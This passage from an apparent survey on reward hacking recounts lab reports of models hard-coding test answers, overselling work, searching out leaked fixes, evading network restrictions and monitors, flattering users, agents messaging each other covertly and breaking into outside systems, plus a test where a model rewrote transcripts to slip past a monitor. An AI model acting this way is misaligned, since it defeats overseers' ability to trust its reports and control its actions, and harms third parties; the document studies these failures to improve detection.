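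The measured rate of reward hacking can depend more on the test than on the model. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, classed 57.1 percent of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking, far above any rate in Thaman's study. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, advises against combining different kinds of exploit into one rate, and doesn't infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models. That caution seems right. The evidence supports the narrower claim that more capable models can exploit more loopholes, while their training and the difficulty of the task largely determine how often they do.

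If exploit rates fall in future models, it may also be hard to tell why. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly enough for people to notice, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch more serious misbehaviour too. If a later model showed far less cheating, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection.

### Behaviour in real use

After release, there is usually no grader and no score to correct. The closest equivalent is the user's approval, which an agent can gain by making its work look better than it is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, looked for this in real coding sessions. It counts an agent as overselling if its account of the work would mislead a reasonable user, for instance by saying tests passed when it never ran them, and as evading monitoring if it weakens a check on its own work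 without permission.

The severe cases, each just under 2 percent of the public sessions, are a small part of the total:

| Sessions | Overselling, all cases | Monitor evasion, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Public, from open-source developers | 34.7% | 14.7% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.7% |

The public sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of coding sessions with more than 63,000 user prompts. Part of the difference between the rows probably comes from how people work, since an agent can evade a review only if the user or the project requires one, and many sessions didn't. One user, whose instructions included detailed review rules, accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases. Without that user, the rate of severe evasion would be roughly 1 percent.

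The figures for individual models do not reliably show whether newer models behave better. Agents using Claude Opus 4.7 oversold their work in 17.4 percent of public sessions, compared with 34.5 percent for Opus 4.6, but there were only 46 sessions with Opus 4.7. For monitor evasion, the rates were 12.5 percent for Opus 4.7 and 16.0 percent for Opus 4.6. Users also chose the model for each job, so the models did different work. Transluce says a fair comparison would require giving each model the same tasks.

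A judge can check an agent's claims against the record of what it did, but it is much harder to show that the agent left out something it should have mentioned, so the true rates may be higher in this respect. Transluce decided not to measure laziness because of the same difficulty. Without the full codebase, Transluce also couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered.

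## Laboratory reports: exploits caught while training was running

A laboratory that is still training a model has more evidence and options than someone judging a finished agent, because the grader is running, the attempts are on file, and the team can go back to a saved checkpoint. Several laboratories have described exploits they caught at this stage. Most of these accounts are short, and none of those below includes both the training step at which an exploit began and when someone noticed it.

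### Poolside's weekend jump

A training run for Laguna M.1, a coding model with 225 billion parameters, alarmed Poolside's staff. By Monday morning, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro had risen 20 percent to about 64 percent, enough for first place on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. Adams and colleagues saw no such jump on other benchmarks.

That mismatch was stronger evidence than the high score. SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual mostly test the same skill, changing the code of real projects, so a model that had become much better at it should have improved on all three. Chance is also unlikely to explain a rise of 20 points, or about 11 if "20%" means a relative increase, because a pass rate near 50 percent on 731 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The likely cause was therefore something specific to SWE-bench Pro.

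The project history still included what was recorded after each bug report, so the model searched it and used the fix it found there as a reference. Poolside repaired the tasks by deleting the later history. Adams and colleagues call this exploit easy to find and fix, but do not say how many hours or days that took.

The comparison between benchmarks worked partly by luck. Adams and colleagues found the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, and a smaller one in SWE-bench Multilingual. If Poolside had compared SWE-bench Pro only with Multi-SWE-bench, both scores might have risen together, which would have looked like real progress. Someone had reported the leak in SWE-bench Pro the year before, so Poolside could have closed it before the run began.

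When the team read more attempts after the first repair, it found the model looking for published solutions online. Blocking the main code-hosting site helped, but setup programs and graders needed that site, and the model also searched elsewhere. Some searches were hard to classify. In one graphics task, the model found a program that solved a similar problem and took ideas from it without copying it, as a good engineer might. Telling the model not to look up solutions reduced the exploiting in early tests but did not end it.

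The released Laguna M.1 scored 49.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro with the history removed, according to Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*. That is about 15 points below Monday's score, but the difference is only a rough guide to how much of the Monday score came from exploits, because the released model may come from a different checkpoint or run. Poolside also ran a judging model over the final test attempts, checked the results by hand, and found no significant reward hacking. The judging model checked only for strategies the team already knew about.

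Poolside automatically tests checkpoints during every training experiment, so the suspicious score may have been available on Saturday. If the exploit took hold on Friday evening, it went undetected for about 60 hours, and much of that delay may have occurred because nobody was looking. An automatic alert when one benchmark score rose much faster than similar ones could have shortened the delay.

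Adams and colleagues do not give the date or the training step, or say what happened to the affected checkpoint. They also do not say whether the training environments had the same leak. Such a leak would help explain the jump, because a model normally earns no reward for its benchmark scores. It probably learned to search project histories in training environments where doing so earned reward. Poolside has since made its results easier for outsiders to check by publishing every attempt from the final tests of a later model, described in *Introducing Laguna S 2.1*.

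### The same leak at other laboratories

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) also describes finding later project history in its environments. To measure the effect, the team trained another model, Qwen3-32B, in unrepaired environments and counted keywords typical of history searches in its attempts. This count needs no judging model and can cover every attempt, so it could reveal a known exploit within a few steps of its first appearance. But it also includes harmless searches and misses exploits that don't use the chosen words. The team then repaired its environments and repeatedly checked that its own model was not exploiting them.

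In *Maco-RL* (2026), the models also found leftover copies of the code they were supposed to write, both in training environments and on two benchmarks. A benchmark that shares the training environments' leak is a poor held-out test, because the exploit raises both scores. The team removed the copies and the history, and restored protected test files so that a model's changes to them could not affect the grade. The paper says the team noticed the exploits during early experiments, but gives no dates or training steps.

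### Qwen3-Coder-Next with and without a blocker

Alibaba's Qwen team knew about the history leak and removed the later history before training Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model with 80 billion parameters. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that late in reinforcement learning, the model still found many new ways to retrieve the published fixes, mostly over the network. Agents need the network to install software and read documentation, so instead of cutting it off, the team added a rule that blocks commands that appear to fetch a project's code from its online repository. The model then receives a message that the action is prohibited.

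The team plotted scores on SWE-bench Verified over the course of training, with and without this blocker. Without it, the model learned to retrieve answers as it became more capable, so its rising score reflected both skill and exploitation. The score measured skill much better with the blocker. The average attempt also grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks.

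The difference between the two curves shows when the runs diverge, but it isn't exactly the exploited share of the score. The two models may also differ in skill, because training puts less pressure on a model to learn to repair bugs when it can look up the fixes. In the GRIFT experiments, a model trained with leaked answers genuinely solved far fewer problems than one trained without them. Subtracting its exploited passes would not have shown how much skill it had failed to learn.

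Longer attempts are an ambiguous sign, because a model might also spend the extra turns searching for a leak. They take longer to check, too. If reading time is proportional to the number of turns, and an attempt from the start of training takes five minutes to read, one from the end takes 13 minutes.

The team inspected attempts by hand and concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated reward hacking. It doesn't say how many attempts it read, so it could have missed a rare exploit. Like the monitors that Wong, Engels and Nanda tested, a blocking rule also lets any method it doesn't recognise earn the full reward. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team still found some retrieved solutions after similar precautions. The blocker probably stopped the methods the team knew about, but it may not have eliminated reward hacking.

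The account dates the new exploits only to "later RL stages" and doesn't report how long they went unnoticed or how long the blocker took to develop.

### Three days of training undone

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two warning signs. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It picked up this habit in environments where the prompt mentioned a reviewer. It also exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by repeatedly adding disclaimers and caveats to its answers.

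Both habits are hard to recognise in the environments that reward them, because a note to a reviewer looks normal when there is a reviewer, and each caveat may be true. The notes stood out only when they spread to tasks where they made no sense. A team could look for such spread by tracking how often unusual phrases occur in unrelated environments across checkpoints.

Going back to a checkpoint works because it restores all of the model's internal settings, which removes everything the model has learned since, including side effects nobody has identified. Repairing the environments and continuing training might not remove the habit. GRPO, for example, compares only attempts at the same task. Once all eight attempts in a group contain a note to the reviewer, none can score higher by leaving it out. If the notes don't lower the score, training puts little pressure on the model to drop them.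 The team could penalise the notes, but the model might then learn a less visible way to please the grader.

The environments still need repair after the checkpoint is restored, because the model would otherwise learn the same habits again from the same rewards. Even an exploit that is rare at the restored checkpoint could become common again within a few dozen steps, so Anthropic also changed the environments.

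The rollback discarded three days of training, including any real skills the model had gained in that time. Three days is more than a third of the length of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. The later a team detects an exploit, the more training it loses, because it has to return to a point before the exploit began. If detection took three weeks, a team might reasonably keep the model and try to remove the exploit with further training.

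Anthropic says the checkpoint came from before the model had learned the behaviour. If so, it decided to roll back within about three days of training after the behaviour began, although rare cases could have occurred earlier. Anthropic doesn't report whether a person or a monitor noticed the notes first, how common they were, how long it took to trace them to particular environments, or whether either habit returned. It published the account on August 31, about six months after the rollback.

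### Reviewing several hundred thousand transcripts

Anthropic also reviews training transcripts routinely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4, released in 2025, was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed while training was running. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training process. Tools based on Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them in stages and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

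The most notable finding was that the model occasionally got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut. The reviewers also found it gaining more access within its environment than the task allowed. These events were so rare that a person reading random transcripts would probably have missed them:

| Behaviour | Share of training attempts | Attempts to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reading time at 5 minutes each |
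|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining extra access within the environment | 0.2% | 1,500 | 125 hours |
| Trying to get around network restrictions | 0.05% | 6,000 | 500 hours |
| Succeeding | 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

Rare behaviour can still be rewarded many times in a large run. In a run as large as R1-Zero's, a success rate of 0.01 percent would mean about 530 rewarded attempts. The true rates may also be higher, because a summary of a long session can omit the one command that would reveal the exploit.

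Anthropic used a second monitor that checks the model's activations for features associated with concepts such as reward hacking and deception. It flags a transcript if a feature's strongest activation would be in the top 1 percent of a comparison set, so each feature also flags about 1 percent of ordinary transcripts. Another program groups the flags and removes uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then review the most concerning groups.

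In one flagged transcript, the model searched for files about how its work would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria. Another revealed a bug in a task that required the model to delete some files. The bug had removed the deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. The result was valid, and nothing in the code or score would have distinguished this attempt from others, but a feature associated with guilt became active as the model considered the workaround. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such attempts could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

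### How well the monitoring works

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test of the training monitor on a varied set of realistic exploits. For about 90 percent of the kinds of exploit tested, the monitor caught attempts often enough that Anthropic would have rated the problem severe during training. The monitor could still miss nearly every attempt at one of the remaining kinds.

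The exploits the monitor missed mostly looked like ordinary work. In some, the model completed only the part of a task that the grader would check, or picked tasks that offered easy points. In another, it stated a wrong answer so confidently that a judging model accepted it. The monitor classed one attempted exploit as inefficient tool use and ignored another because the prompt had described the behaviour as permissible. Anthropic uses such prompts to stop exploiting from spreading into other kinds of misbehaviour.

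Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of detected exploits so that the monitor would be less likely to flag them. After one rewrite, detection rates were 1 to 60 percent lower, but every exploit still counted as severe. With up to 50 rewrites and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40 percent of the exploits below the threshold for severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

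That is a good reason to expect less deliberate hiding, but the monitor still influences what a model learns. Anthropic may repair or remove an environment that the monitor flags, while environments with exploits it misses stay in use. Over several generations of models, the remaining exploits will increasingly be ones the monitor can't detect, even if no model ever tries to evade it.

Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in training longer. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when there are many false alarms and too few reviewers. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and in April it froze all changes to them for about a month.

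Some faults lasted much longer than three days. In about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's training attempts, an error let the program that calculated rewards read the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the error went unnoticed for a long time and had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This was a fault in the training system rather than an exploit, so a monitor that looks for bad behaviour in transcripts was unlikely to find it.

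Developers who correctly recognise an exploit may still be unable to predict how the model will behave elsewhere. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw some reward hacking that loosely resembled the model's later misbehaviour in internal use. The company was concerned but didn't know how the behaviour would carry over to real work, and when it first deployed the model internally, it didn't realise how much risk the model posed.

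### Why published cases make detection look fast

The exploits that laboratories caught early left some trace besides a higher training reward. Poolside saw one benchmark out of line with the others, Anthropic found notes to a reviewer who didn't exist, and several teams could search for commands they already knew to be suspicious. An exploit that used ordinary-looking code and raised every benchmark by half a point a day would not have been caught in any of these ways.

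Laboratories can report only the exploits they have found, so published cases make detection look faster than it is. Suppose a run contains ten exploits. The team finds five of them, after 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 days, and never finds the other five. Its report would give an average delay of about four days, although half of the exploits lasted until the end of training. Laboratories may also prefer to publish the cases they handled well.

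Experiments based on real training environments also leave out exploits that nobody caught. Anthropic chose the 80 environments for *Training a misaligned reward seeker* because monitoring had caught a model exploiting them in a real run or a quality review had found that a model could. The researchers consider the result a plausible picture of training without serious efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking, but exploits that both the monitors and the reviewers missed might have different effects.

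A laboratory with two monitors could use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many exploits both missed, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Suppose one monitor finds 40 exploits, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second monitor found half of the first one's exploits. If it found about half of all exploits, there are about 60 in total. The two monitors together found 50, so about ten remain. This assumes that the monitors miss different exploits. If they tend to miss the same ones, as the judges tested on TRACE did, the true number is higher. Anthropic already has two suitable monitors, one that reads transcripts and one that reads activations, but the accounts described here don't include the overlap between their findings.

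## Laboratory reports: exploits found late in training or after release

Some exploits are found only at the end of training, after release, or in a search of old records months later. Measuring the delay requires four dates: when the behaviour began, when someone noticed it, when the developer understood the cause, and when the developer finished the fix. Laboratories rarely publish all four, but a few have published enough to show which stages took the most time.

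### A habit that user testing missed

Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes wrote code that just returned the values its tests expected, or changed the tests to match its code. In the system card, the report that accompanies a release, Anthropic attributes this behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It typically appeared after several general solutions had failed, particularly when the tests contradicted each other or a few unusual cases didn't fit a general solution.

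People who tried the model before release didn't find the habit, because it was rare in normal use and usually appeared only after a long run of failures. Automatic classifiers found it in the training transcripts, but only late in training, as Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026. That left time for partial fixes before launch. To catch the remaining cases, the system card advises software developers to watch for repeated editing and testing of one file, unexpected changes to test files, and comments that mention a particular test. The model often labelled its special cases in such comments, so a text search would have found many of them.

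Anthropic also ran a broader check, using classifiers on the model's reasoning for 9,833 varied prompts, and found none of this behaviour. By the 3/p rule, that excludes rates above about 0.03 percent, but only for prompts like those. The result would have been falsely reassuring, because the behaviour was specific to long coding sessions. More of the same prompts would not have revealed it. In another test, Anthropic put answer hints in multiple-choice questions and scored how often the model's reasoning acknowledged them. For hints that resembled reward hacking, the score was 0 on both sets of questions.

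Anthropic has not published the training step at which the habit began or the environments that taught it.

### Five days of flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this sycophancy. It fits the definition of reward hacking fairly well, because part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model can earn good ratings by agreeing with people instead of helping them.

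OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its automatic evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial liked the new version. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. The trial was also a poor check because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval should do well in it.

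The update combined several changes, including the new reward, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer and each of three changes adds 0.4 points. A flattering answer then loses 0.6 points with one change and 0.2 with two. With all three it gains 0.2, so training starts to encourage flattery. Testing the changes one at a time or in pairs would not have revealed the problem.

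OpenAI published this explanation on 2 May, five days after the problem became clear. It did not say when during training the flattery began.

### Goblins in three generations of models

Late in 2025, OpenAI's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless but took months to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the diagnosis in unusual detail.

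The company first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had met a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the resulting check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. Those figures didn't look especially alarming. A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, and OpenAI investigated again:

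1. Staff looked at where the word occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblins. Per response, goblins were about 78 times as common with this personality as without it.
2. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training attempts at the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to attempts with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets.
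3. They tracked the words over the course of training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although only attempts with those instructions could earn the Nerdy reward.

Comparing attempts at the same task is a good method, because it rules out some tasks leading to both goblins and high scores. But the 76.2 percent is weaker evidence than it may appear, since a reward unaffected by goblins would still give higher scores to responses containing them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked. The smallest number that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 in favour, and chance would produce 16 or more about once in 75 tries. OpenAI also picked this reward out from others, which makes a chance result more likely. The concentration in Nerdy responses makes the explanation much more convincing. The evidence for the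 spread to other responses is less direct, because something else could have raised both rates together. Training a copy without the Nerdy reward would have tested that.

OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. The filtering took some judgment because mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

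By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training. Developers often reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples used for GPT-5.5. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. Starting from a checkpoint saved before the Nerdy training would not have prevented this if the fine-tuning examples had stayed the same.

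Goblins are also much easier to trace than most exploits because a word search finds them all, while a tendency to state wrong answers confidently has no particular word to search for.

### Anthropic's April freeze

After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic expanded its monitoring from a few classifiers to an automatic review of every environment before and during training. But a person still had to judge each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 flawed environments were arriving faster than the company could filter or repair them.

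A backlog like this can cause a long delay even if the monitor is perfect. Suppose 100 flagged environments arrive each week and reviewers can resolve only 80. After half a year, 520 are waiting, and a new one will wait six and a half weeks. If the flawed environments stay in use during that time, models keep learning from them.

While changes to its production environments were on hold in April, Anthropic rebuilt the underlying software and set a common specification for environments and rewards. Meanwhile, the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

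During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfigured software, but Anthropic doesn't say how common each was. It also doesn't say how long the faulty environments had been in use or which models had trained in them, so readers can't tell when the problems began, only when they were repaired.

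Anthropic doesn't explain why its reviewers dismissed some correct flags, but they may have been partly misled by how often flags on individual attempts are false. In the earlier example, where 1 percent of attempts were exploits, only about a fifth of the monitor's flags were right. If 10 percent of environments are flawed, about three quarters of the same monitor's flags on environments would be right. A reviewer who has learned from attempts that most flags are false would therefore be far too sceptical of flags on environments. Wrongly dismissing a flag on an environment also does more harm, because a flawed environment can go on to produce thousands of bad attempts. Anthropic has since begun tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

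### Ten weeks at OpenAI

From May to July 2026, OpenAI's agents misused an internal software service, first to leave messages for each other and then to reach the internet. Eventually they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it:

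| Date in 2026 | Agents' activity | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First message to other agents | None |
| 26 May | Unintended internet access | One team sees messages and internet access around this time |
| 27 June | Further misuse sets off a security alert | On-call staff trace it to an evaluation and advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use makes the service crash | Staff take the service offline and begin repairs |
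| 7–8 July | Messages and internet access resume | Evaluations have just restarted |
| 11–13 July | Break-in at Hugging Face | None |
| 19–20 July | Misuse of OpenAI's own systems sets off another alert | Staff stop the evaluation and discover the link to Hugging Face |

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives a different account, in which the misuse lasted more than two months and OpenAI knew nothing of it until the crash in early July. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, relied on a conference talk that OpenAI staff gave before the full report came out. According to the full report, the crash came 53 days after the first message, and one team had noticed after about two weeks. By contrast, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew" in late May. One team did,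 but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July crash still didn't understand what the messages meant.

Outsiders have checked only part of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered 26 June to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the May dates.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The team that noticed in May did so more than six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it. Acting on what staff had already seen would have gained far more time than better detection.

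The explanation for the agents' behaviour came even later, when OpenAI reviewed old training attempts after the incident with a monitor improved using what it had since learned. It found that agents had earned rewards for exploits during training without anyone noticing. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original, obtained it, copied it and received a high reward. This kind of cheating had become more common during training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the July activity.

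The same review also showed a sharp rise in the rate of serious unauthorised communication between agents, such as passing data to each other, during one training run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, so a team that tracked only the total would have missed the rise.

Tasks that no model could solve also contributed. The July evaluation had 898 tasks, of which OpenAI's models had never solved 198. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This agrees with the experiments in which harder tasks led to more exploiting. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says that ensuring every task has an intended solution is difficult in runs this large.

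### The summer pauses

Both companies then stopped some of their training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold eight days later. OpenAI acted partly because of the break-in and partly because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

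Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its models entered outside systems during evaluations. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained closed until someone could review them by hand. The company also added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a training environment, and designed it so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

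Under its new alert rule, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. As OpenAI states the rule, people make this decision, although Nolan (2026) describes the pause as automatic in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI is still building a system to stop evaluations when nobody responds.

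On 27 June, the evaluation continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the monitors had rated the alert severe enough, the evaluation would have stopped unless staff could prove the alert false. Requiring such proof would also help with the flags that Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed.

The rule may do little about ordinary reward hacking. It applies to likely violations of critical security boundaries, so a model that hard-codes test answers probably wouldn't trigger it. In a run as fast as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an hour would also be more than enough time for the exploit in the earlier example to go from 1 to 50 percent of attempts.

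OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. But he wants predictable and verifiable limits across the industry instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Searching 481 million transcripts

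A problem can go unnoticed in old records for much longer than ten weeks. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model might have had internet access. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

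So the record went unnoticed in Anthropic's files for about seven months. The first scan missed it because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent didn't find this one, so the detector never received it.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including logs from training environments and from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 770,000 hours to read them, so Claude reviewed them instead. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

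Finding the four incidents by reading transcripts at random would have been impractical. These incidents involved seven runs. If those were the only such runs among the 481 million transcripts, someone would have to read about 167 million to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful but small test. A search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search. One of its existing monitors, meant to catch reckless behaviour, would probably have missed the most serious of the four, because it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. The search could also have missed exploits confined to a training environment, such as an edited test file, because its first stage selected for signs of internet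 access.

### Where the time went

The table puts the cases in order of the earliest known date:

| Case | Began | Noticed | Cause known | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 exploits tests | Unknown | Late in training, before February 2025 | Reward hacking in training, by release; environments unknown | Partly, by release |
| GPT-4o flatters users | Unknown; released 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | Early assessment by 2 May 2025 | About 29 April 2025 |
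| OpenAI's models mention goblins | By November 2025 | November 2025 | Exact date unknown; by 29 April 2026 | Personality retired mid-March 2026; other dates unknown |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | Open internet connection, by August 2026; model's behaviour unexplained | New evaluation safeguards by 31 August 2026 |
| Anthropic's flawed environments | Unknown | By spring 2026 | Unknown for individual environments | From April 2026 |
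| OpenAI's agents misuse an internal service | 12 May 2026 | Late May 2026, by one team | Partly, by 26 August 2026 | First repair failed in July; evaluation stopped 20 July 2026 |

Responding to a problem can take longer than detecting it. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for about two weeks when a team noticed, but nearly eight more weeks passed before the company stopped the evaluation. In the goblin case, the personality was retired about four months after the first clear sighting. In both cases, somebody saw the behaviour early, but it didn't seem serious enough to act on. By contrast, GPT-4o's flattery was plain to many users at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about two days of recognising the problem.

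None of the six cases in the table has an exact date in every column. They are also cases that companies chose to publish or had to explain, so readers can't infer a typical delay from them. For comparison, Anthropic caught Mythos Preview's exploits during the training run and undid three days of training.

### Why the cause takes longer than the symptom

A team can spot a symptom in a single transcript, but to find its cause, they have to know what the model would have done without a particular reward or environment. A training run that mixes many environments doesn't provide that comparison. Every environment changes the same model weights, so a habit learned in one can appear in another, as happened with the goblins.

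Retraining the model with parts of the mix removed would provide the comparison, but it takes a lot of computing. If exactly one of 1,000 environments causes the habit, a team can find it by retraining on half of them, checking whether the habit appears, and repeating the process on whichever half contains the cause. That takes about ten runs, or more if results vary between identical runs, as they did in SimHack.

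The method can also fail completely. If two environments can each produce the habit, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to be the cause. If the habit needs several causes together, as OpenAI suspects with GPT-4o, splitting the causes into two groups makes the habit disappear from both.

Anthropic met these difficulties when it tried to explain its most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had tended to misread evidence that it was on the real internet, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Investigators searched the training records for milder forms of this reasoning, in which the model recognised a rule and then argued that it didn't have to follow it. In 42 percent of the flagged attempts, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check, which makes much of this behaviour close to ordinary reward hacking.

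The share of attempts containing such arguments fell from 3.4 percent early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0 percent late in it. It should have risen if training had rewarded them. Anthropic concludes that training doesn't obviously encourage them. But the overall rate can fall even when the rate in a few environments rises sharply. If the rate went from 3 to 90 percent in one of 100 equally sized environments, the overall rate would rise by less than 0.9 points, and a fall elsewhere could easily cancel that.

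Comparing models didn't answer the question either, because Anthropic changes the mix of environments from one model to the next. The company suspects that reward hacking was the main reason its models differed in their willingness to leave a simulated sandbox. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the model that Anthropic deliberately trained in exploitable environments carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of its production models did. This shows that enough reward hacking in training can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

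The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic branched off from a checkpoint in the middle of Mythos 5's training. The new branch was trained with more environments designed to teach the model to respect limits, such as impossible tasks where only accepting failure earned a reward. Anthropic then rated biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The average was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the new branch. The finished model and the new branch started from the same checkpoint, so differences in earlier training can't explain the gap between them. The added environments reduced biased reasoning, but the experiment doesn't establish what caused it.

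Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this kind, but chose one without them because employees found it more usable. The chosen version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between runs. That version was also trained with a new penalty for unnecessary questions, so the comparison couldn't show which change mattered. Anthropic now considers leaving the environments out a mistake.

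Outside investigators would need much the same evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants them to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use classifiers to count similar incidents in the training data. For deeper investigations, it also recommends removing parts of the training data to measure their effect. Anthropic has given METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend.

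The goblin investigation suggests a first step that requires no retraining. OpenAI compared attempts at the same task, with and without the habit, and found which reward favoured it. To do the same, a team needs the text of its training attempts and a separate score from each reward signal, so it has to start saving both before it knows what to look for.

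## Accounts from environment builders: how slowly the verdict comes back

When a laboratory buys an environment from another company, the laboratory keeps the attempts and scores that contain the evidence of a flaw. The builder knows how the grader works and is best placed to repair it, but may hear about a loophole long after the training run, or never. Nobody seems to have published how long this delay lasts, so what is known about it comes from interviews, prices and complaints from people in the trade.

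### From the builder to the training run

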